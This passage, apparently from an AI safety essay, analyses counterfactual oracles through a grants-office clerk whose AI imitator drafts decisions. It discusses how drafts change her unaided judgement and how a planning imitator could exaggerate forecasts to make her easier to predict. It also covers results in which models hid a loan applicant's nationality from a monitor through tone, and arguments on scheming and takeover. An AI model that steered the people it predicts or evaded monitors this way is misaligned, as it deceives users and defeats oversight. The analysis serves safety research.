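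Replacing the model with a human judge creates another problem. If a colleague compares the letters after the clerk has sent hers, somebody other than the comparator sees the imitator's output, and the imitator can gain by persuading the colleague that the letters agree.

To avoid judging text, the office could have the clerk pick her reason from a fixed list, which the comparator can check exactly, and have a template supply the letter. Alternatively, the imitator could assign a probability to every possible letter, as a language model does word by word. The comparator would then apply the logarithmic loss to the letter she wrote, without judging what it means. But this loss counts every word, so an imitator with limited capacity might reduce it more by learning whether she writes "unfortunately" or "regrettably" than by learning when she refuses. The seal would also have to cover the whole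 model, because the comparator needs the model to calculate the probability of her letter.

### Errors of prediction and faults of the clerk

Even if all six premises hold, the imitator can be wrong. With few unaided decisions on marine research to learn from, it might assign a 0.2 probability of approval to a proposal that the clerk, unaided, would approve with probability 0.6. It gains nothing from the mistake, but the resulting "refuse" draft still lowers her probability of approving to 0.3.

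Dai lists a more worrying version of this among the problems that counterfactual oracles don't solve. An oracle that can only approximate human behaviour may predict a human-like agent with non-human values. He also warns that an oracle built with current techniques might perform very badly while it adjusts to changed conditions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* calls its designs safe and useful, which seemed wrong or misleading to him.

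The imitator also lowers its loss by copying the clerk's faults. Suppose she approves 60 per cent of applications from organisations she knows, but 40 per cent of equally good ones from newcomers. The best forecasts are then 0.6 and 0.4. Treating both groups equally, by forecasting 0.6 for everyone, would raise the imitator's average loss on newcomers from 0.673 to 0.754 nats.

One-word drafts can make her bias worse. If the software drafts "approve" whenever q is above one half, every organisation she knows gets an "approve" draft and every newcomer gets a "refuse" draft. If she follows half of these drafts, she approves 80 per cent of the organisations she knows and 20 per cent of the newcomers, so the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 60. If the software chose the word at random, with probability q of "approve", her approval rates would stay at 60 and 40 per cent. The imitation loss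 is the same under both rules, so the office has to choose between them itself.

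## Lasting effects on the person from earlier episodes

Carry-over is a change in a person's unaided behaviour caused by outputs she saw in earlier assisted episodes. Even if the office hides today's draft from the clerk, she has already read last month's drafts. If those drafts changed how she decides on her own, her unaided decisions depend on the imitator's output, and the fourth premise of the argument fails.

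The proof still holds for any single episode, but it takes the clerk's habit, P(y | x, unaided), as given. With ε at 0.05, she reads nineteen drafts for every file she handles alone, and over months those drafts can change her habit. The imitator then learns the changed habit, and nothing in its training data marks the change.

### How a draft outlasts its episode

The simplest lasting effect of earlier episodes is habit. A clerk who has accepted the AI's draft answer of "approve" on two hundred small community projects may approve the next one just as quickly with no draft on her screen.

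Drafts can also cause her to lose a skill. If they save her from checking budgets, she gets less practice, and in an unaided episode she may miss a shortfall she would once have caught.

Her opinions may change too. She might read a draft and notice a real merit in a kind of project she used to refuse. Or she might look back at the approvals she has signed and conclude that she must think well of such projects.

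Finally, the drafts can change which files reach her without changing her judgement. Applicants notice what the office funds and send more of it. Suppose half her files are borderline, with a best attainable loss of 0.673 nats, and half are clear, with a loss of 0.056. The average is 0.365. If clear files then rise to four-fifths of the total, the average falls to 0.179, although she would decide any given file as before.

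Carry-over can lower or raise the imitator's loss. Habit usually makes the clerk's decisions closer to the drafts, and so easier to forecast. But if she can no longer read a budget, she might approve everything or start guessing, and guessing raises the loss. The premise fails in both cases, because her unaided decisions no longer show how she would decide if she had never worked with the imitator.

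### Drift without a motive

Suppose the clerk receives a steady supply of borderline applications, each of which she would approve with probability 0.6 if unaided. The imitator predicts this probability correctly, and the software's fixed rule turns every 0.6 into an "approve" draft.

Now suppose the drafts have a small lasting effect. Each month, her unaided approval rate closes a tenth of its gap to 1. The gap starts at 0.4 and shrinks to nine-tenths of its size every month, so after n months her rate is

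pₙ = 1 − 0.4 × 0.9ⁿ.

| Months of drafts | Unaided approval rate | Best attainable loss in unaided episodes (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.673 |
| 3 | 0.708 | 0.604 |
| 6 | 0.787 | 0.517 |
| 12 | 0.887 | 0.353 |
| 14 | 0.908 | 0.306 |
| 24 | 0.968 | 0.141 |

Her rate passes 0.9 after 14 months. At exactly 0.9, the best attainable loss is 0.325 nats, less than half of where it began.

The imitator did nothing wrong here. It stated her true probability every month, a fixed rule turned that probability into a word, and she made every scored decision without a draft in front of her. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained had to learn from rewards that influencing users paid off, but this drift happens even if the imitator has no interest in it. (Whether training would produce an imitator that seeks carry-over is a separate question.)

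The loss would fall even if the imitator learned nothing. A copy frozen on the first day, which still outputs 0.6, would go from a loss of 0.673 nats to 0.548 after 14 months. An engineer who watched the loss fall would probably conclude that the imitator was getting better. The office could run a frozen copy as an inexpensive way to detect changes in the clerk or her files, since any trend in its loss must come from one or both of them.

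Where the clerk leans towards refusal, the same rule makes her refuse more often. Newcomers, whose applications she approved 40 per cent of the time, get only "refuse" drafts. If those drafts have the same lasting effect, her approval rate for newcomers falls to 0.4 × 0.9ⁿ after n months. After 14 months, the gap between her unaided approval rates for newcomers and for organisations she knows has grown from 20 percentage points to 82. The imitator learns from these unaided decisions.

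Choosing each word at random, with probability 0.6 of "approve", would remove this steady push. The drafts would recommend approval as often as she grants it, so her rate would on average stay at 0.6. With twenty such drafts a month, chance would typically move her rate by about one percentage point each month. If the imitator kept adjusting its odds to match her, those shifts would add up to about four points over 14 months, with a rise as likely as a fall.

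Random drafts are less useful, though, because they match what she would have decided alone on borderline files only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent if every draft said "approve". They also keep her approval rate steady only if "approve" and "refuse" drafts affect her equally. If "refuse" drafts had twice the lasting effect of "approve" drafts, her rate would fall by 2.4 points in the first month.

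### Words and opinions after the suggestions stop

The figure of a tenth a month is an assumption. Many experiments show that people follow suggestions they can see, but the scoring rule already deals with that effect. Evidence that a figure like this is realistic would have to show an effect that remains after the suggestions have gone, since only that kind of effect breaks the design.

A keyboard that suggests the next word is a kind of imitator, since it predicts the writer's words. *Predictive text encourages predictable writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020) compared image captions that people wrote under different suggestion settings. Captions written with suggestions were shorter and contained fewer words that the system hadn't predicted. The clerk has the same problem under live scoring, but the study provides little evidence about carry-over because the suggestions were on the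 screen at the time. Each of the 109 participants wrote twelve captions, and the suggestions varied from one caption to the next, so any lasting effect would have carried over into captions written under other settings and made the measured difference smaller.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) measured both kinds of effect. In the experiment, 1,506 people in the United States were asked to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model, which the researchers had set up either to favour social media or to criticise it. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those without help to argue that it is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other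 direction.

The participants then answered a survey without the assistant. In the control group, 35 per cent said that social media is good for society, compared with 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant. The assistants had shifted the opinions in the posts by about half a standard deviation and the survey answers by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The comparison is rough because the two scales differ, but most of the influence seems to have disappeared once the suggestions stopped.

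The remaining shift was still large enough to matter for the clerk. Going from 35 to 45 per cent closes about 15 per cent of the gap to 100, and it took a single sitting of a few minutes, so a tenth a month isn't an extravagant guess. But Jakesch and colleagues chose a model whose text strongly favoured one side, and they surveyed people in the same session. They didn't test whether the shift lasted until the next day or whether a second session would have added to it.

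The clerk might not notice such a change in herself. Among participants whose view matched the model's suggestions, only 10 per cent noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that the influence came partly through behaviour, because people without a firm opinion may infer one from what they have just written. The clerk might likewise infer an opinion from the approvals she has signed.

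For word choice, more of the effect remains. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". When the participants described the pictures aloud, they used a word 61 per cent of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 17 per cent of the time if it had used the synonym. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures with no chatbot present. The figures were then 58 and 23 per cent, so about four-fifths of the difference remained. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

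This is clear carry-over, and the random assignment of synonyms rules out most other explanations. But nobody has a reason to care about saying "mug", whereas the clerk has rules, experience and a supervisor to keep her from drifting. The test also came only minutes after the game.

Over longer periods, researchers have studied whether people pick up chatbots' vocabulary. They look at speech because a writer can paste in a chatbot's words without adopting them. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 talks from machine-learning conferences. Words typical of language models, such as "significant", had become more common in both abstracts and talks, though the effect on speech was only beginning to emerge. However, conference speakers often work from prepared notes, which a chatbot may have helped write.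 *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) avoids this problem by tracking 34 words typical of language models in unscripted podcasts.

Yakura and colleagues did the same on a much larger scale, with 824,634 podcast episodes screened for spontaneous conversation. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they built a comparison from words it doesn't favour that had followed the same trend in popularity before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in science and technology podcasts about 44 per cent more often than the comparison predicted. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common. The podcasts can't show which speakers had used ChatGPT and which had picked up the words from other people.

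"Delve" later fell to 15 per cent below its expected level in the same podcasts, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above theirs. By then the public had learned to recognise "delve" as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models had largely stopped using it. Carry-over can therefore fade or reverse. For example, a clerk whose colleagues tease her for following the AI's drafts might start refusing applications that it would approve, in which case her unaided decisions would still depend on those drafts.

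Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor for training language models. The grants office relies on its unaided episodes as the same kind of anchor, something the imitator hasn't influenced.

### Skill after the assistant has gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested directly for lost skill in three randomised experiments. One group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while a control group had no AI. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the answer. They then removed GPT-5 without warning, and both groups attempted three more problems alone.

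| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The first experiment probably overstates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass by copying from the AI, so the control group lost more of its weaker members. The second experiment avoided this by testing people before the AI appeared, and the difference in solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was then too small to distinguish from chance.

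How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so the comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the lower score. But the clerk's one-word draft is an answer, so she is closer to the group that did worse.

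Liu and colleagues tested people right after a 10-to-15-minute session and don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. The participants also gained nothing by answering correctly, while a clerk who stops trying is accountable to the applicants.

In these experiments, losing skill made people harder to predict, so an imitator would have had nothing to gain from that kind of carry-over. A forecaster who knew only the average solve rate in the first experiment would have had a log loss of 0.573 nats on the control group and 0.683 nats on the people who had used AI.

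The closest real-world parallel to unaided episodes comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. It switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others, like the clerk in assisted and unaided episodes. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares the examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the system's introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after it.

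In this case the change would have helped an imitator. For a forecaster who knew only the overall detection rate, the loss in predicting whether a doctor would find an adenoma would have fallen from 0.597 to 0.532 nats, because the doctors had become more likely to find none.

The mix of patients had also changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, including the AI-assisted ones. This is the fourth route, a changed mix of cases, although here the government caused it, not the AI.

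The recorded differences between the patients don't explain the drop. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. It was slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6 per cent of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8 per cent of younger ones. But age alone would explain a six-point fall only if the share of patients aged 60 or over had dropped by about 29 points, far more than those medians suggest. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that exposure to AI was associated with about 31 per cent lower odds of detection.

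Differences that nobody recorded are harder to rule out, since the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients. It is also puzzling that the examinations with AI found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than the same doctors had achieved without help in the autumn. The study can't show whether the winter patients had fewer adenomas to find or the doctors were looking less carefully both with and without AI. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also cautioned against blaming AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only this one study with direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians and treated it as an early signal.

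A newer trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. They measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI and 27.2 per cent after its removal. For less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but that difference disappeared after adjustment for the patients and other factors. Six of the 13 doctors found fewer polyps than before, five found more and two stayed level.

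Both studies may be right, because they measured at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, a break from drafts might restore the clerk's own judgement, though she would have to work without their help in the meantime. But her unaided episodes fall between assisted ones, so her situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors.

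The Norwegian result is also compatible with a real loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends to 24 per cent lower odds of finding a polyp, which would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28.3 to about 23 per cent. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and on average almost two years passed between their first examination in the trial and the phase without AI. Ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the less experienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the phase without AI.

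## Whether training produces an imitator that plans across episodes

The clerk's drift towards approval did not require the imitator to plan. An imitator that did plan could speed up the drift or change its direction. The argument's fifth premise rules this out only by assuming an episode-only objective. A cross-episode objective also includes losses in later episodes, so a higher loss in the current episode can be worthwhile if it reduces later ones.

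### The price of an easier clerk

The draft doesn't enter the loss, so an imitator that chooses the draft's word freely can influence the clerk without increasing its loss. It could give an honest probability and write whichever word would make the clerk most predictable later. If a rule ties the word to q, the imitator has to misstate its forecast to change the draft, which increases its expected loss on that forecast.

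Under one rule, the software writes "approve" with probability q, as stated by the imitator. If the imitator honestly states 0.6 for borderline applications, the clerk's unaided approval rate stays the same on average. If it states 0.9 instead, the software writes "approve" on nine drafts in ten, and her rate moves towards 0.9. The table uses the earlier assumption that the drafts close a tenth of the gap between her rate and q each month.

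| Months of stating 0.9 | Her unaided approval rate | Loss per scored episode (nats) | Compared with honest forecasts and no drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.984 | +0.311 |
| 3 | 0.681 | 0.806 | +0.133 |
| 6 | 0.741 | 0.675 | +0.002 |
| 12 | 0.815 | 0.511 | −0.162 |
| 24 | 0.876 | 0.378 | −0.295 |
| Eventually | 0.900 | 0.325 | −0.348 |

At first the exaggeration adds 0.311 nats of loss per scored episode. Once she has shifted to 0.9, the same forecast is accurate, and the loss per scored episode is 0.348 nats lower than it was before the exaggeration began. If the office scores one borderline file a month, the imitator's total loss is about one nat higher after seven files than if it had never exaggerated, and becomes lower with the sixteenth. A cross-episode imitator makes this trade if enough scored episodes remain, but an episode-only imitator never does, because the reductions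 in loss all come in episodes it doesn't count.

A smaller exaggeration lowers total loss sooner. Stating 0.65 for one month adds 0.005 nats to the loss on that month's scored file and moves her rate to 0.605, which reduces the loss on every later scored file by 0.002 nats, so the imitator's total loss is lower after three more files. In general, the added loss grows with the square of a small exaggeration, while the later reduction grows in proportion to it. Any imitator that gives later losses some weight can therefore lower its weighted total loss by exaggerating slightly. Replacing the imitator every year would limit how far it pushed her, but it wouldn't remove the incentive.

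Because the fixed rule drafts "approve" whenever q is above one half, an imitator can sometimes influence the clerk with very little loss in score. Suppose she would approve a file with probability 0.55. An honest forecast produces an "approve" draft, but stating 0.49 produces a "refuse" draft and lowers the expected score by only 0.007 nats. If refusals have the larger lasting effect on her, a planning imitator would state 0.49.

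### How far ahead training looks

Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* defines the "incentivized episode" as the time horizon that training directly pressures a model to optimize over. The grants office may call each application an episode, but the office's training method determines how long the incentivized episode is.

Gradient descent on a single episode's loss keeps it short, because each update holds the clerk's decision, y, fixed. The derivative of the loss with respect to q is

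−y/q + (1 − y)/(1 − q).

If the imitator outputs 0.9 while she approves with probability 0.6, this derivative averages +3.33, so the update lowers q. The formula has no term that rewards the exaggeration for the easier files it would bring next year.

This doesn't stop the drift, because an imitator that the office keeps retraining still copies the clerk as the drafts change how she works. According to *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026), repeated retraining can settle at a fixed point, but that point need not minimise the performative risk, because each round doesn't account for how the new predictor will change the data.

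A training method can use only the result of the current episode and still favour models that influence later ones. In the comments on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Ofer described an algorithm that randomises all of a model's parameters whenever the model fails an episode and leaves them unchanged whenever it succeeds. The algorithm should eventually settle on a model that succeeds in every future episode, if one exists.

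In the grants office, success could mean correctly predicting the clerk's unaided decision. On borderline files, an imitator that always predicts "approve" fails four times in ten, so it lasts 2.5 scored files on average. If its drafts have already raised her approval rate on these files to 0.968, it lasts about 31. Over time, the office would mostly be running imitators whose drafts keep her decisions predictable, even though the algorithm never compares one episode with another.

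Dai said he had to simulate the algorithm in his head before he saw this, and he asked for a shortcut. Christiano knew of no mechanical test, but he suggested asking whether the algorithm makes a policy with a given property more likely to emerge. Ofer's algorithm clearly does this for the property "takes actions that lead to high rewards in future episodes", because any policy that survives for long must have it. Ofer later agreed that his reasoning doesn't apply to gradient descent, though he thought it still applied to evolutionary algorithms.

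Engineers use an evolutionary method called population-based training, which trains many copies of a system in parallel and, at regular intervals, overwrites the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. Suppose twenty offices each run an imitator with its own clerk, and once a year they copy the imitators with the lowest losses. On borderline files, the lowest loss an imitator can reach is 0.325 nats if its clerk has drifted to 0.9, and 0.673 nats if its clerk has stayed at 0.6. Selection therefore favours the imitator whose clerk has drifted, even if both imitators forecast perfectly and the offices score only unaided episodes.

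People can do the same thing by hand when they choose between versions of a model. Suppose two versions have equal losses in unaided episodes, but on borderline files one drafts "approve" and the other drafts "refuse". If the clerk follows "refuse" drafts nine times in ten, her decision matches them 94 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for "approve" drafts. A manager who chooses by acceptance rate will keep the version that drafts "refuse". Acceptance rates come from assisted episodes, so the first premise, that only losses from unaided episodes shape the imitator, is false even though the training code uses only those losses.

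Choosing between versions by user feedback is strongly tempting because, as Williams and colleagues point out, the feedback is free and fits a company's commercial interests. They also warn that standard evaluations may not detect the manipulation that such feedback teaches a model. A safer method is to have every candidate version submit a sealed forecast of how the clerk will handle the same files without the AI. Any effect earlier drafts had on the clerk then helps every candidate that forecasts her correctly, whichever version wrote those drafts.

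### Experiments with hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike test which learning algorithms make such sacrifices. They call an incentive hidden if the algorithm doesn't respond to it, and they look for changes to training that make the algorithm start responding.

In their first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and is scored by squared error. The best prediction for both is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes trivial to predict. The learner has to accept at least 0.25 of extra error now to make the next round easier.

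The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. The researchers set the agent to count only the current reward, so it should always defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

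Plain gradient training almost never failed either test. Adding population-based training, with no change to the loss or the reward, often produced failures when the population was large. The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and found that cooperation increased with population size and with how often copying occurred.

Surprisingly, population-based training could fail even when it copied agents after every round and so never added up rewards over time. An agent that is cooperating now probably also cooperated in the last round and is now getting the benefit. An agent that starts defecting earns 0.5 once and −0.5 from then on, so it is soon among the agents that get overwritten.

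The same correlation can mislead a learner trained without a population. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it. When the agent counted only current rewards, it still ended up cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, and longer runs of 50,000 steps didn't change this. The agent usually repeated its last move, so its estimate of the value of cooperating included rewards produced by its previous cooperation. However, this happened only with a contrived start, in which the researchers gave the agent a false memory of a bad defection and fixed its starting state. Without that, it always learned to defect.

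An imitator that learned by trial and error could make a similar mistake. Losses would be low in months with many "approve" drafts, and the imitator might attribute a fall in losses to its current drafts when earlier drafts had caused it. Differentiating the loss formula avoids this.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike also tried a remedy they call context swapping, which rotates the learners through copies of the environment so that a different learner benefits from each sacrifice. This brought cooperation close to the baseline in most settings, though cooperation still reached as much as 20 per cent with 10 learners and copying after every round. With swapping, no agent in the Q-learning experiments cooperated most of the time. Rotating imitators between clerks or comparing versions on the same sealed files would apply the same idea.

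Their third experiment simulates a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing people an article increases their interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. Over 20 trials, recommenders trained with population-based training predicted clicks more accurately than those trained the ordinary way, but they also changed the users' interests and the mix of users more. Context swapping didn't help, and the researchers thought it unsuitable because the user populations become different over time and need different predictions.

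The extra shift appeared only at accuracies above 60 per cent. Below that, population-based training moved users less than ordinary training did. So if a weak imitator passes such a test, that is little evidence that a stronger one would.

These are toy environments, and the sacrifice in the first two brings a reward in the next round. The clerk takes months to change, which makes the connection much harder for any outer loop to detect. I think the experiments are better evidence about which methods are suspect than about how often the problem would occur in a real office.

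### The same effect in language models

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, finds a similar pattern in language models. It compares ordinary reinforcement learning, which credits each step with the rewards of later steps, with training that credits each step only with its own reward. In the second method, that reward includes an overseer's judgement of whether the step looks useful for the future, so that the system can still act sensibly over longer tasks.

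In one task, a model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which made the second step trivial. This resembles an imitator that makes the clerk easy to forecast before it forecasts her. A model trained with the short-sighted version also tried easy tests during exploration but didn't learn to write them. It earned less measured reward but wrote better code, judging by tests the researchers had held back.

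In another task, closer to the grants office, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time and cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality without a monitor catching it, by describing the same finances in a warmer or colder tone. With short-sighted training, the model got roughly the best score possible without nationality, and its decisions didn't change when the researchers swapped the nationality label.

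The trick returned when the overseer's judgement depended on outcomes. In one version, the researchers rated each summary by passing it to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and checking the result, and the model learned to send nationality to that copy. An office that rated drafts by the following month's losses would have the same problem, even if it called its training short-sighted.

The parallel isn't exact, because both steps in these language-model tasks belong to one episode, whereas the clerk's drift happens over many. In a grid world with longer sequences, the researchers found that cheating became more likely as the training horizon grew. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced that environment, but its pilot compared only horizons of one and four steps. Farquhar and colleagues say their method removes the incentive that reinforcement learning creates for long plans,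 but doesn't guarantee that the trained model won't pursue one for some other reason.

### Which objective gradient descent leaves behind

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, thought such a reason quite plausible. In the discussion under Dai's post, he called caring about later episodes "non-myopia" and described two ways it could arise. Engineers who use population-based training have asked for performance across episodes, so the fault is in what they asked for. But ordinary training might also produce non-myopia, because a system that cares about the future in general may be simpler, or easier for training to find, than one that cares only about the current episode.

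Hubinger's example came from reinforcement learning, where a system learns to value later steps within an episode. If its actions in one episode can affect the next, it would naturally generalise to valuing steps past the episode boundary, which exists only in the training code. He has also noted that gradient descent doesn't distinguish between an objective limited to one episode and one that spans several. Adding to the loss a term that the current output can't change leaves every update the same, although that term might matter a great deal under a cross-episode objective.

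Dai doubted that a far-sighted system would survive gradient descent. Some of its parameters presumably control how far ahead it looks. If looking ahead raises the loss in the current episode, a small change that makes the system more short-sighted will lower that loss, and training will keep making such changes until the system optimizes only for the present. He added that an oracle trained on single answers has no steps within an episode, so it has no tendency to value later steps that could carry over to later episodes.

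Dai's reasoning seems right to me when influencing the person raises the imitator's loss in scored episodes. If the imitator states a probability of 0.9 when the clerk's probability is 0.6, it adds 0.311 nats to its expected loss each time, and gradient descent would correct that quickly. But this reasoning depends on the rule that ties the draft to q. If the imitator chooses its own words, it can forecast honestly and still plan through its drafts. The planning then doesn't affect the loss, so training has no signal to remove it.

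The pressure is also weak when the exaggeration is small. Stating 0.65 instead of 0.6 raises the average loss by 0.005 nats, but the difference on any single file is much larger and can go either way. The office would need about 1,500 scored borderline files before the average difference was two standard errors above zero. With 20,000 applications a year, half of them borderline, and an unaided share of 0.05, that would take three years. Until then, a preference for simpler objectives of the kind Hubinger described might outweigh the gradient.

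A far-sighted imitator might also forecast honestly throughout training because it recognises that exaggeration would bring corrections. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this would last. Reasoning that a system never uses in training takes up capacity without improving its results, so it may gradually be lost. But *Fitness-Seekers* also warns that developers who select against misbehaviour they can see may be left with "influence-seekers", which will give up reward in the current episode to stay in use. Similarly, an office that discarded every imitator it caught exaggerating could end up with one that exaggerated too little to catch.

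Christiano thought the discussion should start from training. In another exchange about oracles, he objected to the inference that a model won't manipulate because manipulation doesn't raise the reward. He wanted arguments that a model with a certain property exists and that training will find it. The argument from the six premises shows only which outputs would raise the reward, so it needs the fifth premise to connect it to what a trained imitator does. Christiano viewed that connection fairly favourably, saying that most algorithms in common use are known to converge, at least roughly, to optimising the reward in each episode.

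### Imitating a person who plans

The clerk also plans, and may refuse a decent application in March because she expects better ones in June and the budget has to last until December. An imitator that forecasts her well has to represent that planning in some form. Krueger warned in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that a flexible system trained on human decisions should learn an approximation of the planning behind them, but probably not an exact one. It might learn to plan as the person does without learning how far ahead the person plans. For example, an imitator might pick up the clerk's habit of protecting future budgets but not that she plans only as far as December.

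Krueger was unsure how much this mattered. He listed several reasons it might not, including that small mistakes in the copy could be harmless and that engineers could restrict the system to models that don't plan.

Cohen and Hutter answered him in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025). (This is the same Michael Cohen who had questioned Dai about imitation in 2019.) They mainly argue that a good imitator does what the person would do. Nobody has ever taken control of humanity, so an imitator that did so would be a very bad imitation. They also found it implausible that a system would learn that people plan like people in most situations and like perfect optimisers in a few, because an advanced learning algorithm would probably make any small correction to its model of the person that fit the data better.

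This is a strong reply to the fear of extinction, which they set out to refute. It is weaker in the clerk's case because the behaviour at issue is much less conspicuous. An imitator that states 0.65 instead of 0.6 is still a very good imitation of a grants officer, whereas a system that seizes power looks nothing like one.

Hubinger and others have suggested that a goal-directed part of a network might imitate well during training so that it can act on its own goals later. Cohen and Hutter answer that training would keep such a part only because it improves the current prediction, so the part need not represent a world that continues after the next update. They add that if all it does during training is approve an honest forecast from another part of the network, a constant could do the same job, and training should put its parameters to better use. They concede that this second argument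 depends on the network's design and isn't conclusive.

Their first argument assumes that the system never observes its outputs affecting the outside world. That assumption fails if the grants office lets the imitator keep learning from unaided episodes and includes past drafts among its inputs. The clerk's approval rate rises after months of "approve" drafts, and an imitator that learns this connection will predict her decisions better. It would then have the information it needs to plan across episodes, but still no reason to do so.

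The office could leave past drafts out of the inputs. The imitator's forecasts would then reflect the drift only after it had appeared in her decisions. Even in the first month under the fixed rule, when her rate moves fastest, from 0.60 to 0.64, using a month-old forecast would add only about 0.003 nats of loss per scored file.

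## Influence through other AI systems, sub-questions and corrupted records

The clerk's scored decisions may not be her own, even if she never sees the imitator's output and the imitator never plans ahead. Another AI system may show her its draft of the same decision, she may ask an AI about part of the file, or somebody else may enter the decision under her name. The imitator then predicts the recorded decision correctly, and the office mistakes that decision for her unaided judgement.

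### Several assistants and their random draws

Armstrong and O'Rourke say that if an erasure hides one oracle's answer, its users must not put the same question to a second oracle. Let E₁ and E₂ be the erasures of the first and second oracles' answers. The first oracle's best answer is E(F | E₁), the expected value of F if nobody reads that oracle's answer. Its users want E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value if nobody reads either answer. If the first oracle predicts that they will ask the second, its answer will include the second oracle's influence on F.

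For the clerk, let F be 1 if she approves the borderline application and 0 if she refuses. Suppose that whenever the selection draw hides the first imitator's draft, she opens a second assistant. It drafts "approve", and its own draw hides that draft 5 per cent of the time. Then

E(F | E₁) = 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.79

E(F | E₁, E₂) = 0.6.

The first imitator scores best by outputting 0.79. The seal and the comparator both work, but the imitator is mostly predicting what a clerk will do after just reading an "approve" draft.

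Armstrong's *Contest* applied a similar rule and required entrants to justify running several oracles on one problem. A commenter on *Oracle paper*, a forum post about the same design, suggested that the oracle could instead assume that people will ignore all its future answers as well as the current one. Users could then ask again. This might work for an oracle that can reason about a world it has never observed. But the office's imitator learns from scored episodes, so it can learn how the clerk decides without AI only if some of those episodes actually involve no AI.

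A commenter told Dai that the problem can arise even if nobody asks twice. Several groups might each build a counterfactual oracle for the stock market. If they don't share a random number generator, then when one group hides its oracle's answer, the public can still read the others. The oracles then learn from one another's influence and may eventually make manipulative predictions. The commenter had no detailed model of this. Dai vaguely agreed but asked for a specific example.

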